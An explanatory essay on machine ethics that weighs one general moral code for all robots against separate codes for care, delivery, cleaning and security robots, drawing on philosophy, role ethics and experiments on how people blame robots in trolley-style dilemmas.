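# One moral code for all robots, or one for each kind?

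## What are the two ways of giving robots a moral code?

Machine ethics combines computer science and moral philosophy to study how engineers can build robots and software that take moral considerations into account when they act. Robots clean floors, carry parcels, assist older people, patrol buildings and drive on public roads, and each job involves different moral situations. Designers can either write a separate moral model for each kind of robot or build one general model and adjust it to each robot's body, job and surroundings.

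A moral model is the part of a robot's design that ranks, permits or forbids actions on moral grounds. It can consist of written rules or behaviour the robot learned in training, and its content is the robot's moral code. A type-specific model serves only one kind of robot, such as care robots. A general model serves many kinds, so it needs adaptation. Designers, owners or the robot's own sensors supply facts, rules or settings about the particular machine and its context, which change what the model requires in practice.

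The computer scientist Vivek Nallur (2020) observes in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that people do not expect the same ethics from a self-driving car as from a healthcare robot, yet researchers still picture an ethical machine as one that applies very general ideas from philosophy to its own field. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) supports this with a survey of 48 ethical machines, almost three in four of which had no specific domain. That figure reflects what the designers aimed for more than what they achieved, since over half offered no evaluation or only an informal one, and only about a quarter used a robot, real or simulated.

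### One corridor, four robots

Suppose late one evening a woman is lying on the floor of a corridor in a retirement home. Four robots pass her, each with ordinary equipment for its work.

| Robot | What it can sense | What it can do | What people expect of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | An obstacle at floor level | Stop, turn, go round | To leave her unhurt |
| Delivery robot | A human shape, through its cameras | Stop, play a message, call a remote operator | To keep clear, and perhaps to report |
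| Care robot | Her face and voice, and her record of falls | Talk to her, stay with her, call a nurse | To find out what is wrong and get help |
| Security robot | A person, the hour, and the state of the doors | Record, ask questions, alert a control room | To establish who is there and whether anyone is in danger |

The vacuum cleaner has the least to decide, but even its work raises moral questions. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2022) asks whether it should suck up a ladybird or steer around it, and mentions attempts to equip a prototype with a module that takes animals' lives into account. The delivery robot's choice is harder if its parcel contains another resident's medicine. Its maker has to specify whether, after calling the operator, the robot should wait beside the woman or drive on.

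The care robot faces the most delicate choice. Misselhorn asks whether a care system should inform relatives or a medical service when somebody has not moved for a while, and how long it should wait first. The answer depends on the person's autonomy, privacy and physical health, and on the relatives' worries. The woman may have fallen, or she may be stretching a bad back and not want anyone told. The security robot also has to allow for an intruder, so its maker may want it to film the scene, which would be useful after a break-in but would invade the privacy of a resident who has collapsed in her nightclothes.

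A supporter of separate codes will see four lists of duties here, while a supporter of a general model will see four machines using the means they have to carry out one duty, to get help to someone who may need it. Both descriptions can lead to the same conduct, so this case gives no reason to prefer either. They can lead to different conduct when something happens that the lists leave out. If the woman asks the delivery robot to fetch her neighbour, a code that covers only parcels and obstacles has no rule for her request. A robot with a general model would at least have a principle to start from, though it might apply it badly.

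### Body, job and setting

The four robots differ in several ways, so "kind of robot" is ambiguous. It can refer to a robot's body, job or setting.

In *How to build nice robots*, the philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2025) lists five things that shape what a moral principle demands of a particular machine: its cognitive capacities, the actions open to it, its resources (such as time and memory), its environment, and the other agents around it. The first three belong more or less to the body, if the robot's computer counts as part of it. A robot without arms has no duty to lift the woman from the floor, but this difference in duties gives little support to separate codes, because a general model that includes the fact "no arms" reaches the same result. Differences in cognitive capacity are a better argument for separate codes. A program can respond only to what its method can represent, so a cheap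 vacuum cleaner that registers only "obstacle" has no use for a principle about people in distress.

A robot's role is the job it does among people, together with the duties and permissions that go with that job. An owner could load the guard's software onto the care robot's chassis, and the same wheels and cameras would then have a different role. If duties follow roles, the reason is moral and has little to do with hardware. Scheutz and Arnold, quoted in *Taking Turing by Surprise* (2018), expect robots to have particular jobs before they become general actors in society. However, *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) notes that some machines have no single purpose.

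Setting covers the last two items on Stenseke's list. The vacuum cleaner can do the same job with the same body in a private flat, on a hospital ward or in a railway station, but be subject to different norms in each. A norm is a rule that requires, permits or forbids something in a given context and that a community expects its members to follow. The context is the set of facts about place, people and task that determine which norms apply. Setting can also affect who should write the code. Misselhorn suggests that a household robot that affects only one person could follow that person's moral outlook, whereas binding law should govern a machine that operates in public and affects other people's vital interests.

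An argument about one of these senses may not hold for the others. Evidence that nurses and guards have different duties does not show that a two-legged guard needs a different code from a wheeled one, or that a care robot should behave the same way in a clinic and a bedroom.

### Which machines the choice concerns

A machine can do good or harm without having a moral model. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted ethical agents into four classes. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. One of Moor's examples is the robotic camel jockey in Qatar, which reduces the need to exploit children as riders. An implicit ethical agent is built to be safe or secure, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount or an aircraft alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the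 ground. An explicit ethical agent holds general principles and adjusts or interprets them to fit the situation. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, makes moral judgements too, but also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something).

The choice between type-specific and general models mainly concerns explicit agents, and neither option requires a full ethical agent. Explicit agents need not follow written rules. Tolmeijer and colleagues included machines that learn from data, so long as they were explicitly sensitive to ethical variables. The choice also applies to some implicit agents. The vacuum cleaner's designer can do all the moral thinking in advance and give the machine only a bumper and an instruction to stop, which is the simplest kind of type-specific model. A general model that adapts while the robot is running cannot be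 this simple, because the robot has to pick out the morally relevant facts for itself.

Moor's category of explicit agents fits either model. His description of them refers to general principles and varied situations, which sounds like the general model. But he also expected robots to decide well in some situations and poorly in others, and thought that competence in a limited set of situations might be enough, for example in disaster relief.

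Stenseke recounts van Wynsberghe and Robbins's argument that machines in morally charged places need only be safe. A heart monitor does not have to reason about right and wrong, because it reports to doctors, who make the moral decisions. Misselhorn answers that safety is one value among several, and that a care system that always put avoiding health risks first would violate the autonomy of the person in its care. This answer is convincing for care robots but much less so for robot vacuum cleaners. Designers therefore have to decide which robots need explicit moral reasoning before they choose between one moral model and many.

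### Asimov's laws as a code for every robot

The best-known general code is the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov set out in a 1942 short story. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. The laws don't mention a robot's body, job or setting, so a vacuum cleaner and a nursing robot would have the same duties to anyone they met.

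Moor points out that under the First Law, robots might have to roam the world looking for harm to prevent, and a robot assistant might interfere with its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. A role would normally limit such a duty, but the laws don't assign any. Stenseke argues in an earlier paper, *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), that a rule such as "do not harm others" may look trivial to people, but what it takes to apply it varies enormously with context.

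Nallur describes an experiment by Vanderelst and Winfield that shows how much a general code leaves to the engineer. They programmed the laws into a small humanoid robot. Every few seconds, a "consequence engine" predicted how the robot's planned action would affect the world and the robot, and penalized any violation, with the heaviest penalty for breaking the First Law. If the prediction was bad enough, the engine interrupted the plan and set a new goal. To make these predictions, it needed a model of the robot, including its controller, and of the robot's surroundings. An engineer putting the same laws into a different machine would therefore need a different model.

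### Between separate codes and a single model

Most designs fall between the two extremes and can be classified by when the designer takes the robot's kind into account. Stenseke divides the path from ethical theory to working machine into four steps: interpreting the theory, deciding how it should guide decisions, turning that guidance into an algorithm, and deploying the algorithm in a particular setting. Each step leaves room for interpretation, and a designer can consider the robot's kind at any of them.

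With fully separate codes, the work is divided by kind of robot from the first step. One team asks nurses what a care robot owes a resident who has fallen, another asks security staff and lawyers about a guard robot, and the two teams may never discuss what they learn. A narrow scope makes the work more manageable, according to Tolmeijer and colleagues, but the process for one domain may not transfer to another.

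Designers can also share a method but end up with separate codes. GenEth, an eldercare system that Nallur describes, generalises from cases that already have an accepted judgement, so it can handle cases that differ from its examples. A team could apply the same procedure to cases about parcels and corridors and get a different code for delivery robots. Configurable frameworks, a little under a tenth of the systems in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, let whoever installs them choose even the ethical theory. Calling such tools "general" is confusing, because the code they produce may suit only one kind of robot.

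A moral code can be split into a shared core of rules for every robot and modules that add rules for each kind. In the residence, the core might forbid every robot to injure the woman and require any robot that can alert a human to do so. The care module would require the robot to speak to her before telephoning her family, and the security module would allow filming at the entrances. Somebody then has to decide which rule takes priority when a module conflicts with the core. Misselhorn describes a similar design, in which a robot starts with a fixed framework of values and learns how to apply them in its context. That framework depends on where the robot will work, so it may not be common to all robots.

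The most general option is one model for all robots. Each robot works out where it is, what its job is and who is present, and derives its conduct from principles that every other robot shares. Nallur regards something like this as the goal. In Nallur's view, the same machine should handle different contexts by changing how much credence it gives to each ethical theory, while staying consistent within any one context. Nallur also proposes domain-specific ethics as a step towards that goal, which makes the two options stages of one programme. Stenseke wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet deploy a generic moral machine in any environment they liked, and that designers had to consider domain and surroundings well before deployment. That judgement was about the technology of the time and could change as the technology improves.

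### How to compare the options

These designs have to be compared one standard at a time, because no single score will rank them. Stenseke hoped to develop a moral benchmark, a shared test like those researchers use for image recognition, but came to doubt that one could work, because there is no straightforward way to measure two moral machines in different environments against each other.

The first consideration is whether a moral code fits the robot's job, since people buy robots to do something. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe the purpose of a moral machine as carrying out certain tasks, such as looking after older people, morally. It is hard to find a standard for "moral" because lay opinion differs between cultures, experts disagree, and the law doesn't cover most everyday matters, including most lies.

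How a robot behaves in unforeseen cases should be judged separately, because a robot can suit its job well in ordinary situations and fail in an unusual one. Nallur calls an agent "ethically complete" if it can deal ethically with all situations, including those its designer did not anticipate. Probably no existing robot meets that description. A more practical test is how much harm a design does in situations its rules or training don't cover.

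Consistency means that robots treat like cases alike. If the delivery robot calls for help and the security robot only files a report, the woman in the corridor can fairly ask why. The robots' owner may have a good answer, such as a difference in role, so different behavior alone does not prove inconsistency.

Giving robots a moral code takes design work, computing power and checking. Part of the checking is verification, which means showing from a system's design how it will decide, rather than sampling its outputs. Nallur cites a project on unmanned aircraft in which verifying just four properties took four days. This work multiplies with the number of kinds of robot if each kind has its own model, and may multiply with the number of contexts if all robots share a general one.

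How easily people can oversee a robot depends on whether they can find out why it acted as it did, correct the fault, and tell which other robots share that fault. Nallur warns that one small slip in the code in the Asimov experiment could have completely reversed the robot's priorities. A slip like that stays within one kind of robot if the model is type-specific, but with a general model, both the slip and its repair can reach every machine that runs the model.

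## Should a robot's duties depend on its job?

One argument for separate codes is based on the work robots do. A nurse and a security guard owe different things to a woman lying on a corridor floor, and a robot that takes over part of either job might take over its duties too. Designers could then ask what a good care robot or a good guard robot would do, instead of looking for a morality that suits every machine.

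### The argument from roles

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz discussed this argument in 2016 as an objection to their own view. They were criticising the moral Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its moral answers or conduct from a person's. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges or reasoning badly, so they wanted designers to verify how it decides. The objection is that imitation might be good enough within a single job. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

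1. Robots will have particular jobs before they are general actors in society.
2. A robot's job determines which moral situations it meets.
3. A robot is morally competent if it handles the situations it meets.
4. Its moral competence can therefore stop at the edge of its job.

Arnold and Scheutz partly agreed with this. They thought robots were unlikely to leave the factory as "free-ranging citizens of the world", and accepted the need to ask what limited set of tasks a robot must accomplish at minimum. But they replied that a companion robot may come upon an injured child. *Taking Turing by Surprise* opens a section with the objection and leaves out the reply, so readers could easily think that Arnold and Scheutz wanted to confine a robot's morality to its job.

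The injured child is a counterexample to the second step. A job determines a robot's tasks, but a robot that moves among people also encounters other things that happen nearby. How much this matters depends on the setting. A welding robot in a locked cage won't come across a child unless something has gone badly wrong, whereas a delivery robot on a pavement passes children every day.

A supporter of separate codes can add a rule about injured bystanders to the companion robot's code. That covers the case of the child, but delivery, cleaning and security robots need the same rule, so the separate codes start to share a set of core rules.

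Even if all four steps were sound, they would show only that a robot needs a part of morality, not that this part differs from the morality that applies to everyone else. Similarly, the same chemistry applies to a pharmacist and a research chemist, even though the pharmacist needs to know less of it.

### Role ethics for robots

Role ethics offers a reason to think that robots' duties themselves differ with their jobs. It holds that people have duties as teachers, parents, doctors or friends, and not just as human beings. *Confucian robot ethics* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2019) explored a role-based approach because theories built on general rules had run into philosophical and computing problems. *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2021) then compared Western and Confucian versions of the approach.

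In both traditions, a role sets standards for the person who holds it. Zhu and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Pettigrove, in which "felon" merely describes a person, while "engineer" also implies standards that the person should meet. Such standards help strangers deal with each other. The philosopher Dare gives the example of taking a child to an emergency department. Dare knows nothing about the doctor they will see, but knows what to expect from the norms of the doctor's role. Robots could benefit in the same way, since most people who meet one in a corridor will know only its apparent job.

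Western writers disagree about whether roles are the foundation of morality. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus thought that everyone has a universal role as a rational being, which comes before local roles such as sibling, guest or teacher. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, holds that people can give up a role if it makes their duties conflict. Swanton objects that a role is not necessarily good, so we need some other way to judge which roles deserve to be filled. Zhu and colleagues similarly ask whether all robots should share some norms regardless of where they work. If they should, the result is a shared core of norms with modules for particular jobs.

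The version of Confucian role ethics that Ames and Rosemont defend treats a person as the sum of the roles they live out with others. People become good by practising these roles together, first in the family and then beyond it. Classical Confucianism names five central relationships: parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger sibling, ruler and minister, and friend and friend. Zhu and colleagues point out that not all of these fit robots, and that some would impose sexist hierarchies. They suggest a different set: owner and owned, adept and novice, supervisor and subordinate, teammates, and friends.

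These relationships don't correspond to kinds of robot. A care robot could be a nurse's subordinate, a resident's friend and another robot's teammate in one shift, and a delivery robot could be a subordinate too. A designer who takes the Confucian version seriously would want a model that tracks who has which relationship with whom. Such a model could run on many kinds of robot, so role ethics supports type-specific models less than its name suggests.

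The Confucian version also gives robots a duty to help people become better. *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* argues that a robot should be willing to rebuke someone who proposes to break a shared norm, even if the rebuke is impolite. This duty would apply to any robot that talks and takes part in social life, whatever its job.

Wen (2021) proposed combining roles with norms, and Wen, Han and Williams built a working version in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*. Each rule in their system links an action to a context and a relationship, and labels the action obligatory, permissible or forbidden. One rule forbids a teacher from giving answers to a student who is taking an exam. When a student asks the robot for the answer to question 7, the program searches for a matching rule and finds this one, so the robot refuses. The robot's explanation can mention the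 exam, the teacher's role, both or neither.

Wen and colleagues showed 120 people videos of a robot refusing commands in an office, an exam room, a machine shop and a conference room. They measured how much people trusted the robot, how confident they were that they understood it, and how intelligent it seemed. They concluded that choosing the best way to explain a refusal requires a subtle understanding of what the listener has in mind. They tested how people receive explanations and did not test whether the robot had the right duties.

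### Can a robot hold a role?

In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) denies that robots can have the kind of role that brings moral duties. Miller distinguishes organisations from institutions. An organisation coordinates people's actions towards a shared end, good or bad, whereas an institution's end is a collective good, such as security for the police or knowledge for universities. Institutional roles such as teacher and police officer therefore include rights and duties, many of them moral.

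Miller accepts that robots can fill simple organisational roles. Two robots can lift a piano onto a truck, each adjusting to the other's movements, and robots that did such work regularly might have the role of moving and storing furniture in a warehouse. The holder of an institutional role must also be subject to authority, able to justify its conduct, and able to recognise moral considerations and act for their sake. Robots meet none of these conditions, in Miller's view, so a care robot performs tasks in a care home without holding an institutional role there. Miller limits the claim to existing robots and declines to speculate about future ones.

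Designers can set standards for a robot's conduct without settling this dispute. A maker can require a care robot to keep residents' secrets even if the duty to keep them belongs to the people who run the home. Miller also holds that only a robot's operators, designers and owners can be accountable for what it does. On that view, "the robot's duties" is shorthand for the standards these people must make the robot meet, and those standards can still vary with the job.

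Permissions are harder to transfer. A police officer may arrest a suspect because an institution has given the officer that right. If a robot cannot hold the office, doing an officer's work does not give it an officer's powers. A designer who copies a human job description into a robot could therefore program it to do things that nobody has authorised it to do. A human may have to make the arrest, or the law may have to authorise the robot separately.

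Miller's other objection is that a robot cannot detect innocence, so its designer has to replace the moral idea with something that sensors can pick up. A rule against intentionally killing innocent people might become a rule against firing at bipeds who carry no weapon or wear no uniform of a certain description. This substitute fails when spies and terrorists dress as civilians. A care robot has a milder version of this problem if its substitute for "in distress" is "lying on the floor", because the woman stretching her back would set it off.

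Miller concludes that robots should stick to specialised tasks in limited domains with precise rules. Yet Miller also thinks moral principles are inherently general. Teachers owe fairness to students and police officers owe it to suspects, and proportionality limits the use of force by police in peacetime and by soldiers in war. The principles stay the same, but applying them to each setting takes judgement, which Miller thinks robots lack. One can therefore recommend narrow machines while believing in a single morality, though this argument for them weakens as robots get better at judging unfamiliar situations.

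### One principle can give different verdicts

Robots with different jobs can have different duties under the same moral code. Many people would want a care robot to keep quiet about what it learns at a bedside and a security robot to report what it sees at a door. Both robots could be following one principle, which is to pass on personal information only as far as preventing serious harm requires. A resident's story about her first marriage threatens nobody, so the care robot keeps it private, while the security robot reports a stranger forcing a door at night because the stranger may be dangerous. The robots act differently because the facts of their situations differ, as with the robot that had no arms to lift the woman.

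A robot's job can be one of the facts that determine what a general duty requires. If a care home has promised its residents confidentiality, the general duty to keep promises requires the home's robots to be discreet in ways that a robot in the street need not be. Similarly, a general principle against helping people cheat can explain the exam rule. A friend or a librarian shouldn't help the student cheat either, and a teacher may give out the answers once the exam is over, so the role alone does not determine whether giving the answers is wrong.

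This way of explaining the differences assumes that general principles exist. Moral generalists think they do, and that sound moral judgement depends on them. Particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, think that a consideration can count in favour of an action in one case and count for nothing, or against it, in another. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but it gives me none if you stole the book from a library. Generalists reply that the principle should be reworded as "return things to whoever has a right to them". Particularists expect every reworded principle to have exceptions too.

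Particularists emphasize context, but that is not a reason to write separate codes, because a code for care robots is still a set of general rules covering thousands of different residents. A rule to tell a nurse whenever a resident refuses medication will help most residents and wrong a few. A consistent particularist would object to that rule as much as to a rule for all robots, and would prefer a machine that compares each case with earlier ones, or a human who decides.

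W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, took a position between strict rules and pure judgement. He listed several prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty conflicts with them. They include keeping promises, making up for wrongs, showing gratitude, being just, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring anyone. The duties have no fixed ranking, so when they conflict, a person has to judge which matters most in the circumstances. Ross thought, for example, that someone who had promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise to help the victims of an accident.

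The companion robot that finds an injured child is in much the same position. Its job gives it a reason to stay with its owner, but the child's injury gives it a stronger reason to stop and help. It still has a duty to its owner, so it should tell the owner what is happening and come back afterwards. A code that covered only the companion's job would leave out the duty to help the child.

Ross's list would make a plausible shared core, but it does not include a way to weigh the duties. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot caregiver whose patient refuses to take medication. The robot's role requires it both to improve the patient's wellbeing and to respect the patient's agency, and the robot cannot work out which comes first from its role alone. They conclude that robots need principles more fundamental than roles. That is correct but incomplete, because even with Ross's duties someone has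 to decide how much the refusal should count, and the answer may be different for a vitamin pill and for insulin. Designers could set the weights separately for each job while keeping the list the same for every robot.

### When a role overrides a general duty

Testing whether a robot's role matters morally in itself requires changing the role and keeping everything else the same. If two robots with different roles hear the same words, know the same facts and can take the same actions with the same effects, but should still act differently, the difference in roles is the reason.

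Zhu and colleagues report Dare's view that professional institutions create special obligations, which may permit professionals to violate parts of ordinary morality. A defence lawyer, for example, may have to keep quiet about a client's confession to an old burglary, while a neighbour who heard the same confession perhaps ought to go to the police. Suppose a resident confesses the burglary to a counselling robot, and a security robot hears her repeat it. If the counselling robot should keep the secret and the security robot should report it, the counselling robot's role duty has overridden a general duty to report.

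A defender of a single moral code can still explain the counsellor's exception. People need someone they can speak to freely, so a general concern for their welfare justifies an institution that guarantees secrecy, and the institution justifies the counsellor's silence. On this account, the exception lasts only as long as the institution does some good. Separate moralities would require a role duty that binds even when no general principle supports it.

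Confucian scholars disagree about whether such duties exist. According to Zhu and colleagues, Bell distinguishes the strong claim that roles determine our moral obligations from the weak claim that they constrain what we ought to do. Ames supports the strong claim. Bell prefers the weak one, because the duties attached to a role change over time and because one person's roles can conflict. Bell thinks people should carry out their role duties unless these violate fundamental principles such as human rights. Ni replies on behalf of Ames and Rosemont that roles were never meant to give fixed answers, and that right and wrong emerge from how particular people live their roles. Higgins worries that strong demands to conform to roles can oppress people who perform theirs in unusual ways.

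The weak claim is safer for robots, mainly because a company can invent a robot's role in an afternoon. The role of parent grew out of long practice in many communities, and even professional roles have been argued over for generations. A robot's duties must therefore also answer to some standard outside its role. Otherwise, a firm that sold debt-collecting robots could give them a duty to frighten people by writing it into the job description.

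An engineer who accepts that a role duty can override a general one can still choose either design. A general model can include an exception for counselling robots, and a type-specific model can omit the duty to report. Either robot would keep the resident's secret. As in the corridor example, the two robots would behave differently only in a case that the type-specific model leaves out, such as a resident who says she is planning another burglary.

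### Standards for each role and community

One can also argue for different standards on political grounds, without settling what duties ultimately are. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the usual aim of making AI systems satisfy human preferences. They argue that a system should meet normative standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in it should negotiate those standards. People could agree on norms for each system as they design it, or in advance for whole classes of systems. For instance, self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, and AI assistants should avoid harmful language.

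Developers often ask people to compare two outputs from an AI system and then train it to produce the kind that people favour. As part of their case, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that these answers look like preferences but are usually judgements of how good something is of its kind, such as how well a robot achieves its goal. Such judgements can guide a system in the context where people made them but are unlikely to generalise beyond it. This counts against training a model on one robot's job and assuming that it has learned morality.

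Their other reasons are practical. People with conflicting values can agree on a few requirements for a self-driving car without agreeing about how to live, and a machine can learn a limited set of constraints more easily than it can infer the preferences of millions of people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think no realistic developer has an incentive to build a single system that serves all of humanity impartially. Many systems with different standards would better suit a world of competing makers and users.

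Two features of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal bring it closer to a general model. They expect an assistant to avoid harming or endangering other people, whomever it serves, and this duty seems to apply to every role. They also count "general-purpose assistant" as a role. They say a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person and may refuse to harm others. A household robot with that role would need a moral model about as broad as its owner's life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that combining solutions for narrow contexts will not be enough for more general systems.

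Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that standards should vary even more finely. They use "appropriateness" to mean people's sense of what to do, say or wear in a given situation. Among strangers, it rests on norms, which communities maintain by showing approval and disapproval. Some norms are explicit, like laws, and others are implicit, like how close to stand to somebody in conversation. Leibo and colleagues think a single standard for all situations would be counterproductive, because a system designed to please every audience would please none. They would prefer many AI systems that communities of users can customise.

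Most of their examples concern speech, such as letting a comedy-writing program swear but not a program that teaches kindergarten. The argument also works well for similar robot conduct, such as how loudly to speak or whether to knock before entering a bedroom. It is less convincing for injuries, because every community wants its delivery robots to avoid hitting people.

Leibo and colleagues would dispute that this leaves an easy common core. They follow the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who denies that people build their own culture's morality on a core that all humans share. A morality that everybody could accept would have to be thin, and people would disagree about how much to spend on even a thin goal. This is a fair warning about the limits of a shared core, but it does not rule one out. Robot makers need agreement about conduct, not the reasons for it. Almost everyone would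 want a robot to get help for an injured child, though people may disagree about whether every delivery robot must carry the sensors to notice one, and who should pay for them.

Leibo and colleagues also say that appropriate conduct is not always good conduct, since people once considered slavery appropriate. They cite research by Babcock and colleagues showing that women volunteer for, and are asked to take on, more than their share of necessary but unrewarding tasks. An office robot that learned its role by watching the staff might bring those tasks to women first, and would be following the local norm correctly. Negotiated standards offer some protection against this if the people the norm disadvantages take part in the negotiation.

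Roles can still be a very efficient way to instruct a machine. Leibo and colleagues recall an old problem in which a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but set stray mobile phones aside for their owners. Researchers once expected to have to specify such common sense bit by bit. A robot that runs on a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of human writing, already has much of this knowledge, so its operator can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. Leibo and colleagues expect such systems to fail mostly by forgetting their assigned role.

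That instruction conveys more than a list of cleaning duties. A human janitor has a general moral sense, and would stop mopping to help an injured child. Employers take this for granted in anyone they hire and don't write it into the contract, so a designer who writes a robot's moral code from the job description alone leaves it out.

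## Do people expect different conduct from different kinds of robot?

Designers also have a practical reason to write separate codes if people want a care robot to act differently from a guard robot, or a robot with a face to act differently from one without. Since about 2015, psychologists have tested what people expect of robots, mostly through online experiments in which participants read short stories about life and death. Most of these experiments compare a machine with a human, and few compare one kind of robot with another, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether to use separate codes or a general one.

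### A robot at the railway switch

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) made the first comparison of this sort, using two online experiments with 316 people in total. They used a version of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards one. In their version, a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine could save four miners by diverting a train towards a fifth. Diverting the train is the utilitarian choice because fewer people die, while leaving it alone fits deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they produce a better result.

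Participants expected the robot, more strongly than the human, to make the sacrifice by diverting the train. In their summary of the other results, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023, *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*) report that far fewer people thought the sacrifice morally wrong when the robot made it. People blamed the human much more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot almost equally for either. Researchers call this difference in how much the choice affects people's judgement the human-robot asymmetry. It can exist whether people blame robots more or less than humans overall.

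### What the robot looks like

The participants in 2015 had only a verbal description, so they might have pictured anything from a box on wheels to an android from a film. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) added drawings. Some people saw a mechanical-looking robot and others a humanoid one, but both groups read the same words. Other participants read about a human repairman, or about an AI with no body that watched the mine through cameras. After learning what the agent had done, people said whether it was morally wrong, then used a slider to rate how much blame the agent deserved, from none to the most possible.

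The table shows how much more people blamed an agent for sacrificing one miner than for letting four die. A negative number means they blamed it more for letting the four die.

| Experiment | Participants, all conditions | Human | Mechanical-looking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, neutral wording | 633 | +20.1 | −7.4 |
| Second | 941 | +18.1 | +13.4 |
| Third, with pictures | 423 | +17.7 | −5.1 |

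In the first experiment, the gap between the human and the mechanical robot was large enough that it would rarely arise by chance alone (p = .014). However, it disappeared when the story described directing the train towards the single miner instead of switching it onto a side rail. People judged the humanoid robot much as they judged the human, blaming it 10.3 points more for making the sacrifice than for not making it. Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that people accept the sacrifice more readily from a robot than from a human only if the robot looks like a machine.

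The evidence for that conclusion is thin. A claim about appearance needs a direct comparison between the two robots. In the first experiment that comparison gave p = .11, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in nine if the drawings had no effect. The pattern did not appear in the second experiment, the largest, where people blamed every agent more for making the sacrifice than for not making it. It returned in the third experiment but was weaker (p = .08). That experiment also had a version without pictures, in which people gave the human 53.0 points of blame for acting and 22.3 for not acting, and gave the robot 26.4 in both cases. The published p-value for this difference is .031, but the published test statistic gives about .06 on the usual two-sided test.

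The bodiless AI doesn't fit the explanation either. If people treat machines more like humans the more human they look, they should have treated the AI least like a human, yet they blamed it in much the same pattern as they blamed a human. Malle and Scheutz had no ready explanation, but suspected that people have no clear picture of an AI and fall back on what would be right or wrong in general.

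Neuroscience News describes a later University of Helsinki project, *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality of Their Decisions*, in which participants read trolley-like stories about a human, an ordinary robot, a somewhat humanoid "iRobot" or a strongly humanoid "iClooney". They judged the humanoid robots' decisions less ethically sound than the same decisions by the human or the ordinary robot. In the earlier project, a humanlike body brought the robot closer to the human standard, whereas here it led people to judge the robot more harshly than the human. Appearance may well affect moral judgement, but a designer could not derive a rule for humanoid robots from these results.

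### Permissible acts and blameworthy agents

People judge whether an act is permissible by comparing it with a norm. Blame is a judgement of the agent, and Zhang and colleagues explain that it also depends on whether the agent caused the harm, intended it, had reasons for acting and could have prevented the outcome. Suppose the care robot in the corridor leaves the woman on the floor because the wireless network has failed and it cannot call a nurse. The robot has not done what a care robot should do, but few people would blame it, and they might reasonably blame whoever runs the network.

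Experiments can give different results depending on which judgement they measure. Malle and Scheutz found the asymmetry only in blame; none of their three experiments showed a reliable asymmetry in judgements of wrongness. In the first experiment, 16.9 per cent of participants rejected the idea that an artificial agent could do moral wrong, while 35.5 per cent refused to blame one. Many of those who refused set the blame slider to zero, which lowers the average blame for robots whatever the robot did.

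In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) used the same coal mine scenario but left the decision to the repairman, who asked a human or robot assistant for advice. They recruited 555 people and excluded those who rejected the premise, including nearly 39 per cent of those who had read about a robot. The remaining participants blamed the robot adviser more than the human one, especially for advising against the sacrifice (5.3 for the robot and 3.4 for the human, on a scale from 0 to 10). But they trusted both advisers more when they recommended the sacrifice.

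The second result matters more for a designer. Participants preferred the same advice from a robot as from a human, though the blame scores alone might suggest that people hold robots to a separate standard. The blame scores are therefore not a good reason for an engineer to write a special rule for robot advisers.

### Cars, hospitals and rescues

People seem reluctant to let machines make moral decisions in many lines of work. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) ran nine studies and found this aversion in driving, law, medicine and the military. They traced it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. Because this objection applies to machines in all these fields, it is little evidence of whether a military robot should follow different rules from a medical one.

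The two questions are easily confused in the case of driving. Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, told 254 people about a car that must hit either two pedestrians or one. Participants rated how permissible the driver's choice was on a five-point scale, before and after they learned the outcome. Swerving into the one pedestrian averaged 4.02 for a human driver and 2.94 for an AI system. Carrying straight on into the two averaged 3.03 for the human and 2.43 for the AI. Participants thus preferred swerving for both drivers, but rated the AI lower for either choice.

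A second experiment, with 269 people, gave some support to a separate standard for cars. The car could now spare the two pedestrians only by going over a cliff and killing the person in the driver's seat. Participants still favoured the sacrifice when the human driver chose it, but when the AI was in control, their ratings of the two choices did not reliably differ. Dong and colleagues suggest that people may be unsure what an AI should do when its own driver's life is at stake. However, sacrificing oneself is morally different from sacrificing someone else, and the change may reflect that difference more than the kind of machine that is driving.

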